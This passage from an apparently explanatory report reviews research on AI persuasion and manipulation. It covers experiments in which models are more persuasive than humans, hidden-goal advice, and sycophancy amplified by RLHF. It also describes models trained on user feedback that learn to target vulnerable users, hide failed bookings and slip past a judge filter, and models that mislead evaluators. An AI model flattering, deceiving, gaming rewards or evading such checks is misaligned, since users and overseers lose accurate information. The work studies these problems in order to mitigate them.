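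In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor making it interactive was clearly more persuasive than sending a generic message. The tailoring result fits the small effect of personal information in the British experiments, but the interaction result differs from Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

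Participants' opinions changed in all these experiments. Presumably some participants learned accurate facts and sensibly revised their views, while others were deceived by false claims. The average shift doesn't show how many people were in each group.

### Debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people could match AI systems at changing opinions on ten British policy questions. The people they tried to persuade weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The best human persuaders could win prizes, which went up to £1,000 for everyone except the randomly chosen laypeople.

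| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues announced a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then spent eight hours coaching 43 of the debaters. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made about 50% more claims than before, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could have been chance.

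Limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed was more effective. Without the limit, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With it, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. This approach doesn't require identifying specific tactics to prohibit. However, it only made the AI as persuasive as very good human persuaders, who could still shift opinions by nearly 10 points.

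Listeners were bad at judging the accuracy of what they heard. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. Across persuaders, the total number of claims predicted changes in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

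Whether this counts as manipulation depends on why the number of claims matters. More claims may make a listener more likely to hear an argument relevant to her, in which case she is weighing reasons. Or she may take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, as people often reasonably do, and the AI may be exploiting that habit. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. They also suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections. The engineer at the clinic would have the same trouble thinking of objections to a report that gave her 37 reasons to approve the migration.

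The AI could also get people to act. In a separate experiment, people talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This is reassuring for political opinion, unless people have such conversations repeatedly, but less so for an overseer who authorises actions, because an approval takes effect immediately.

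The participants were paid to spend a median of 14 minutes in a text conversation with a stranger. People may be less patient outside an experiment, and they may trust a friend or a doctor more than either kind of persuader. But an overseer's job requires her to read what her AI agent sends her.

### Confident arguments for wrong answers

Political questions rarely have agreed answers, so it is hard to say when a changed opinion is a mistake. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, avoided this problem by using a quiz. They paid 888 people to answer ten two-choice questions correctly. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader who argued for the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and the wrong answer on the rest. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024,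 or another participant whom the researchers paid for successful persuasion.

People who worked alone answered 70.2 per cent of the questions correctly. The others gave the following percentages of correct answers.

| The persuader argued for | Claude | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| The wrong answer | 55.1 | 62.4 |

Claude therefore helped people more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and misled them more when it argued for the wrong one. If it had argued for each equally often, its listeners would have averaged about 69 per cent, slightly below the score of people working alone. They couldn't tell its good arguments from its bad ones well enough to benefit.

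This is much clearer evidence of subverted judgement than a change in political opinion. The participants wanted the right answer, earned money for it, and got it less often because of what Claude told them. The researchers had also warned them that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

Some participants learned to be suspicious. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in getting people to choose its answer, but lost about one point of this lead with each question. Most of the decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. When someone remained at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time afterwards, instead of 72.6 per cent. People need to catch a system being wrong to learn this suspicion, which is easier with a trivia question they know the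 answer to than with a database migration they have never seen.

In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, deceptive arguments also reduced accuracy, from 75.3 per cent among people working alone to 57.8 per cent. But DeepSeek, unlike the first model, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's confidence was part of the reason. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and these words were associated with greater compliance. In the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems used fewer of these words than humans did, and that allowing for the difference didn't reduce the AI's advantage. The AI's advantage seems to have had different causes in the two experiments, so a developer who banned emphatic language might reduce the influence seen in the quiz without affecting the influence seen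 in the policy conversations. The ban would also apply when the system was confident and right, and Claude's arguments for the right answer had helped people considerably in the quiz.

### Influence without argument

Restricting what an AI system says doesn't cover influence without words. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan gave an early demonstration of such influence in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in simple games. They then trained a second system to steer the network's choices, and used it on real people.

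In one game, participants repeatedly chose between two options, and some choices earned a reward. Before each choice, an AI system decided which options would carry a reward. It had to give both options the same number of rewards over the whole game, so neither was better. It still got people to choose its target option about 70 per cent of the time. It did this partly by placing the other option's rewards at moments when the person was unlikely to choose it and so would probably miss them.

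Like the person who saw data on only one of two options, the participants saw only real information. They formed a preference that the complete record wouldn't have supported, and they couldn't tell what was missing. This is a good example of subverted judgement, though in a very simple setting. The researchers also arranged the order of symbols so that people made more mistakes when deciding whether to press a button, and steered how much people invested with a partner in a trust game.

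A list of forbidden tactics probably wouldn't include the timing of rewards. The system needed only a model of how people choose and a target to find this tactic without anyone describing it. An AI agent at work could influence its overseer in a similar way through the order in which it presents tasks or when it asks for permission. The game doesn't show how well this would work on someone who knows her job and cares about the outcome.

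*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes experiments in which a neural network calculated small changes to images that altered how people classified them. The changes affected machines far more than people, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit them in practice. Still, the changes influence people without giving them an argument to evaluate, so checking the accompanying text would not reveal the influence.

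### Agreement in long conversations

People who use a chatbot for advice or companionship may exchange hundreds of messages with it, far more than experiments usually allow. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude models to classify the conversations and summarise groups of them, so that nobody had to read users' messages.

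The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They found severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). Less severe cases were more common, especially when people discussed personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

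Most often, the user suggested a false belief and Claude enthusiastically agreed; Claude rarely invented one itself. In one group of conversations, users presented ordinary events, such as technical faults, as evidence that people were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". The users then built on Claude's answers and asked for more confirmation. In most conversations with at least moderate potential for false beliefs, the problem got worse over time.

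Some people acted on their new beliefs by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Others sent romantic or family messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Visible signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values appeared in 0.018 per cent. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because users who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

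Users' ratings give some indication of whether they noticed. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief received a higher share of positive ratings than average. This suggests that people can like a conversation that misleads them, which matters when developers use ratings to train a model. Conversations that led users to act against their values received a lower share of positive ratings than average, partly because the researchers often identified such actions by the regret that users expressed.

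The study had no comparison group, so some of these users might have adopted the same beliefs without Claude. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person over weeks or months. Some users treated Claude as a therapist or a romantic partner, and both false beliefs and regretted actions were more common when users showed strong attachment to it. This doesn't establish that attachment makes people easier to influence, since people in distress may be more likely both to become attached and to form false beliefs.

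Like the video feed, this wouldn't clearly count as manipulation under most philosophical definitions, and the users had asked for Claude's opinion. But a person who checks a suspicion with an adviser that always agrees is worse at judging it than she realises. A ban on flattery would probably cover the most extravagant replies, but it would be harder to ban agreement itself, because an honest assistant should also say "you're right" when the user is right.

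### Hidden goals in ordinary advice

People who ask a chatbot for advice may not know that its developer or operator has told it to pursue some other goal. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who discussed everyday questions such as whether to start investing with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the researchers had told the model to steer the person towards a harmful goal, such as spending more money or becoming dependent on AI. In others, they had given it a goal that would benefit the person, or no hidden goal. Participants learned about the hidden goals only afterwards.

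Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Ratings changed by an average of about 16 points in either direction, but the typical change was close to zero. The 16-point average doesn't measure how well the steering worked, because it includes people who moved away from the hidden goal and people who just gave a slightly different answer the second time.

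An earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues, summarised by Shen and colleagues, provides better evidence that hidden goals can harm people's decisions. Participants shifted towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions when their assistant had a hidden manipulative goal. An assistant given only the goal was nearly as effective as one also given explicit psychological strategies. A developer who removed the strategies but left the goal would therefore have prevented little of the harm.

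Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing methods of detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs most. They had a language model check all 1,035 conversations for things like deception or manipulative tactics, using instructions from four earlier projects. Eight of the nine resulting measures had no reliable relation to the size of the belief change. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the model had been, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in how participants ranked by belief change.

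Random changes in people's ratings would weaken any such correlation, so the detectors may be somewhat better than they appear from these figures. But the changes were partly predictable. When the researchers asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating, the predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Some of this success may come from the initial rating, because someone who starts near 100 has little room to move up.

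The detectors may still be good at recognising manipulative language, which is their purpose. But a clumsy guilt trip can be easy to detect and change nobody's mind, while a friendly answer that recommends the wrong investment may contain no manipulative language. Google DeepMind also compared manipulative cues with their effects in a study of 10,101 people. If developers trained a model until the detectors found nothing, they would know its language had changed, but they would have to measure people's beliefs and decisions to find out whether its influence had changed too.

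## How training on human approval produces manipulation

In most of those experiments, AI systems influenced people because researchers had told them to. Training on human approval can produce similar behaviour without anyone asking for it. A model gives slightly different answers to the same question, people reward some of them for the wrong reasons, and training makes such answers more common. One well-documented result is sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

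### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model that predicts people's ratings is the reward model. If people prefer response a to response b with probability P, a standard method gives the responses rewards that satisfy

P = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

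When the developer trains the main model on these rewards, a penalty keeps it from moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the probability of a response y after training is proportional to

(probability of y before training) × exp(β r(y)).

Here β is the optimisation pressure, or how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose that 1 in 20 of the clinic agent's reports is slanted by chance before training. If overseers prefer the slanted report to the plain one in 60 per cent of comparisons, the slanted report's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of a slanted report by 1.5. If overseers prefer it in only 40 per cent, each unit divides the odds by 1.5.

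| Optimisation pressure (β) | Slanted reports if overseers prefer them 60% of the time | Slanted reports if overseers prefer them 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 7% | 3% |
| 5 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 75% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 99% | less than 0.01% |

If overseers slightly prefer slanted reports, training on their approval produces an agent that writes almost nothing else, whereas a slight preference for plain reports nearly eliminates the slant. Training can strengthen the slant only if the agent sometimes writes slanted reports. Likewise, Shapira and colleagues show that the effect disappears if a model is so sure of its answer that the user's opinion makes no difference.

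In this example, every slanted report gets the same reward. Real rewards vary, and strong optimisation favours the answers with the highest rewards. A few sycophantic answers with exceptionally high rewards can therefore make sycophancy more common, even if honest corrections score better on average.

### How often people reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and others, 2023) analysed comparisons people had already made between answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. According to Shapira and colleagues, this held after the researchers allowed for truthfulness and other qualities.

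Shapira and colleagues then checked whether publicly available reward models had learned the same preference. They had a language model answer factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, writing 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing responses got higher rewards on average.

When the researchers generated several responses to a question and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. Generating more responses to choose from strengthened both effects. Training on human feedback can therefore make a model more honest on one question and more sycophantic on another, depending on what people rewarded.

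People probably reward agreement with a mistake because they find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive, or because they share the mistake. If sharing the mistake matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. If they are right, users' own ratings are a riskier source of training data than ratings from people outside the conversation.

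### Training on simulated users

Companies still have good reason to train on users' ratings, since a thumbs up or thumbs down is free to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of what can go wrong. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

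In four settings, other language models played the users and rated each of the model's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model to reply more like the first group and less like the second, collected new conversations, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

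| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | A booking that seemed to succeed | Hide the fact that the booking system had failed |
| Advice on actions | A user who took a risk and enjoyed it | Play down the dangers so that the user would take the risk |
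| Politics | Agreement with the user | Endorse the user's views, however extreme |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all cases, except for some of its advice on actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. The researchers gave it no examples of manipulation to copy, so it could find what worked only through random variation in its own replies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering stealing medicines to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

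The booking assistant could hide a failed booking by claiming that it had gone through, carrying on as if it had never tried, or suggesting that the trip was a bad idea. These methods worked because users couldn't see its exchanges with the booking system. An overseer who knows an agent's work only from its reports has the same problem.

#### Singling out vulnerable users

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about a drug habit wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users gave higher ratings to responsible advice. The model could read notes on each user, much as a commercial chatbot with a memory feature can. The notes on users who would reward bad advice included traits such as being gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

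The model learned to give harmful advice to vulnerable users and sensible advice to everyone else, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. Encouraging drug use among all users would have lost it far more approval than it gained. By telling the two groups apart, the model could get good ratings from both.

In another version, half the users were vulnerable, and the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to give the harmful advice to users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when the notes described users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

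In a further version, vulnerable and other users began with identical messages, so the model had to identify the vulnerable ones as the conversation went on. It made many mistakes, but still gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users, compared with 20 per cent of those with other users. Removing personal data from a system would therefore make targeting less accurate without preventing it.

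A model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who will judge its answers, so it can learn tactics that work on raters in general but can't adapt them to one person's weaknesses. An AI agent that works with the same overseer every day can adapt its tactics to that person much more easily.

#### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two published tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The models often scored no worse than before training, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2 per cent of users had done so, there was no difference from the scores before training. Standard test questions don't contain the signs of vulnerability that trigger the harmful behaviour, and the rarer the targeted users are, the less likely a general test is to include those signs.

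But the behaviour spread beyond the conversations used in training. For example, the model trained to give advice on actions also lied consistently about bookings. The tests missed this change in the model, which the researchers could detect only in situations like those where the model had learned it.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. This reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and almost never led to better advice. In one case, the model wrote that it would avoid mentioning the negative consequences of a man's addiction so that he would feel supported. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they already want to do.

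Someone reading that reasoning could have spotted the plan to leave out the consequences, but would usually have found nothing if they looked only for malicious intentions. The reasoning is also weak evidence of the model's actual aims, because written reasoning may misrepresent how a model reaches its answer, and the instructions had put unusually strong pressure on this model to explain its motives.

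### Two attempts to prevent it

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. They used two public datasets of paired answers, labelled by which answer was more helpful or less harmful. Even when this data made up 75 per cent of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was solved.

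The other attempt used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions:

- The judge answered a general question about whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful.
- The judge answered the same question with a written set of principles to follow.
- The judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed everything above 2.
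- The judge answered the general question, and the researchers used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid.

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version of it was clearly best, and combining the advantages of different versions didn't help. The booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead began discouraging people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A user would eventually discover that a ticket didn't exist, but might never suspect a remark about the weather.

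This is a small example of the nearest unblocked strategy. Admitting the failure still earned bad ratings, so the filter left the original incentive in place. It removed the model's most obvious way of avoiding those ratings, and training strengthened another that got past the judge. Although the judge could see the failed attempts to book, and the researchers had told it that hiding errors was a form of deception, it still passed many conversations in which the assistant steered the user away.

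A better judge might have solved the booking problem, but it would not have fixed filtering's failure in therapy talk and politics, where the judge already recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations. The model learned from the borderline conversations that remained, then produced replies much worse than any it had trained on. In three of the four versions, filtering only dropped rejected conversations from the data, so training did not discourage the model from having similar ones.

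### How far the simulation can be trusted

No real person rated anything in these experiments. The booking system always failed, and people who took the risks in the advice setting always enjoyed them, conditions that Williams and colleagues admit are unrealistic. The experiments therefore can't show how often a commercial chatbot would behave this way.

The researchers reply that only a few real users would have to behave like the simulated ones. Their 2 per cent result supports this for therapy talk, though they assumed that figure rather than estimating how many people are vulnerable. Their argument also depends on real ratings being as clear and consistent as the simulated ones. If vulnerable users rarely gave ratings, or gave them for unrelated reasons, the model would have much less to learn from.

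The results don't depend on one particular model. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Longer conversations didn't make the behaviour much worse, but training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a better training method would have produced more manipulation.

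### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models either to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

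Training barely improved the answers but made people more likely to approve them. The middle column below shows the share of all judgements that were wrong. The last column shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
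|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier.

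Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem from the model's internal activity. Their method worked very well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned from human feedback to mislead people. Developers who test a detector only on deception they have planted may therefore overestimate how well it works.

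#### A dispute about the set-up

The question-answering results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training process had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

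When the critics supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They also found that training had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

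*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that shortened inputs are common in practice. They withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long document either.

That fairly describes some overseers, including the engineer at the clinic, whose approval may depend largely on how convincing the report sounds. But the agent usually has the information it needs to be right, unlike most of the question-answering models. The experiment shows that training can reward persuasion when it can't reward accuracy, but not that ordinary training on paid raters' judgements has this effect.

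Carroll also worked on the simulated-user experiments. He and his fellow critics agree that training for approval gives a system an incentive to mislead people, and they think this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model not only flattered users but also, without anyone intending it, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

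The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't shown how much each change contributed, so the episode is weaker evidence about the cause than a controlled experiment would be.

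The company's checks missed the new version's sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. But the trial relied on much the same signals as the new reward, including thumbs up and thumbs down, so a model that had become better at pleasing people would do well whether or not its advice had improved. Users' ratings of Claude had a similar weakness.

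Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. The company released it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to block releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

The fault was so obvious that OpenAI recognised it within days. A model that flattered only a few vulnerable users would be much harder to catch. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If 2 per cent of them were as vulnerable as the simulated users, that would be 10 million people, but their conversations would hardly affect an average across all users.

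### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Developers can try to correct the reward, a smaller change than redesigning the training goal so that influencing people earns no reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a model agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps such agreement from becoming more common than it was before training. In the clinic example, the equivalent penalty is 0.41 per slanted report, which would keep slanted reports at 5 per cent however strong the optimisation pressure.

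In an earlier experiment, Papadatos and Freedman found that a penalty of this kind reduces sycophancy when developers generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their version, so they don't know whether its smaller correction would preserve more of the benefits of human feedback.

The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement. A model's response can support a user's belief through the facts it includes and omits, without ever saying that the user is right. If training penalizes agreement heavily but the detector is imperfect, the model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Even a perfect detector would not have caught the booking assistant that talked people out of their trips, because it was disagreeing with them.

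## Forbidding a list of manipulative tactics

A penalty for agreement targets one way of pleasing people. Developers can extend the idea to a list of tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt. They define each tactic and build a detector, usually a second language model that checks replies for it. They can then block the replies it flags, remove them from the training data, penalise them during training, or refuse to release a model that produces too many. This method doesn't require a general definition of manipulation, but the list has to include the tactics that matter and the detector has to recognise them.

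### Choosing what to list

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, give one of the fullest lists in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They sort the features that help an AI system persuade people into six groups, which they call mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Some of its features |
|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, mirroring the user, agreeing with the user |
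| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Saying "I", using a human name, simulating emotions |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views, mood or personality |
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, misrepresenting its identity |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, social pressure, scapegoating, threats |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, decoy options, cherry-picking |

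Companies forbid harmful outcomes, such as text that encourages self-harm, more often than they forbid manipulative tactics. But whether an outcome is harmful can depend on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore focus on how AI systems influence people. Developers can check a conversation for guilt trips without knowing what the user did afterwards.

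Many of the features in the table are harmless in themselves, and a developer who banned them all would also ban politeness. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation. Someone with a history of burnout deserves to hear different reasons for taking a break than someone without that history. They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session.

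They call an exhaustive list infeasible, because there are too many possible mechanisms and too little research on them, and they kept only those with clear links to persuasion in existing studies. This limits speculation but also excludes any method that researchers have not yet studied.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose eight tactics from the earlier work to measure, after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics.

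| Cue | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes someone feel that acting, or failing to act, is wrong or harmful |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates real dangers or invents new ones |
| Othering and maligning | Attributes bad qualities to another group, or blames it unfairly |
| Doubt in the environment | Undermines confidence in other people or institutions, such as the news media |
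| Doubt in perception | Makes someone question their own memory, abilities or point of view |
| False promises | Offers a reward that it cannot ensure and that is very unlikely to arrive |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses someone to follow the norms of a person, a group or society |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pushes someone to decide by stressing a deadline or a limited supply |

Flattery, agreement, defaults and cherry-picking appear in the earlier taxonomy but not among the eight cues. A detector would therefore flag at most the last line of the slanted migration report, which gives the real date the supplier's discount ends. If the agent dropped that line, the report would contain none of the eight cues and would still hide the deletion of the backups at step fourteen.

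### Whether the cues change minds

Akbulut and colleagues tested the eight cues in nine studies with 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, each in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 and then learned more about the subject in one of three ways, which the researchers assigned at random:

- **Cue instructions.** They talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
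- **Goal only.** They talked to the same model with a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues. The researchers told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- **Cards.** They read a set of cards, which also favoured one side.

In the policy studies, people considered proposals such as a reform of farm subsidies in India. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. The researchers told participants afterwards that the funds and supplements were fictitious.

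The researchers recorded two kinds of change in belief. People who began in the middle of the scale, or on the side that the AI or the cards favoured, counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the favoured end. People who began on the opposite side counted as flipping if they crossed the midpoint. The researchers also recorded whether people would act, first in principle, for instance by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and then with money, by giving up or investing part of their bonus.

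A judge model checked the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of the tested model's replies when that model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only a goal, a drop of about 70 per cent. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues.

The model was nearly as persuasive without the cue instructions, which suggests that the cues did not account for most of its effect. Among people who initially opposed its position on a policy, about 49 per cent changed sides when the model had been told to use the cues and 46 per cent when it had been given only the goal, compared with 31 per cent of those who read cards. Donation rates hardly differed, with 15 per cent of participants giving money after talking to either version of the model and 12 per cent after reading the cards.

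The table below gives the results for all three subjects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high with the AI as with the cards, and a ratio of 1 means they were the same. The last column shows whether the two AI conditions differed by more than chance would easily explain.

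| Subject and outcome | Cue instructions | Goal only | Clear difference between the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 1.46 | 1.39 | No |
| Policy: belief flipped | 2.10 | 1.83 | No |
| Policy: action in principle | 1.34 | 1.25 | No |
| Policy: money | 1.25 | 1.25 | No |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 4.76 | 3.53 | Yes |
| Finance: belief flipped | 3.44 | 3.05 | No |
| Finance: action in principle | 1.20 | 1.16 | No |
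| Finance: money | 1.52 | 1.38 | No |
| Health: belief strengthened | 1.04 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Health: belief flipped | 1.42 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Health: action in principle | 1.07 | 1.05 | No |
| Health: money | 1.16 | 1.02 | No |

There were three exceptions. In finance, 49 per cent of the people who already leaned towards the model's preferred fund strengthened that preference under cue instructions, compared with 42 per cent under the goal alone and 17 per cent with cards. In health, the instructions raised the share who flipped from 41 to 55 per cent and the share who strengthened their preference from 50 to 59 per cent. With only a goal, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences about supplements.

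The health results are hard to interpret. The health cards were made to look like reviews from a focus group, and they changed more minds than the cards on other subjects. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it stick rigidly to its instructions.

The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the judge model only on that subject. Outcomes barely differed in those conversations. The three exceptions, where the instructions clearly made a difference to the outcome, are all in finance and health, so nobody knows how many cues the model used in them.

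Cue instructions may still have made a difference too small to detect. The published counts are compatible with an effect on the share of people who flipped on policy ranging from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of about 10. The odds ratio is also higher under cue instructions in eleven of the twelve rows and equal in the other. The rows aren't independent, since the same people appear in several of them, but the pattern suggests that the instructions helped a little.

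### What the results imply for coverage

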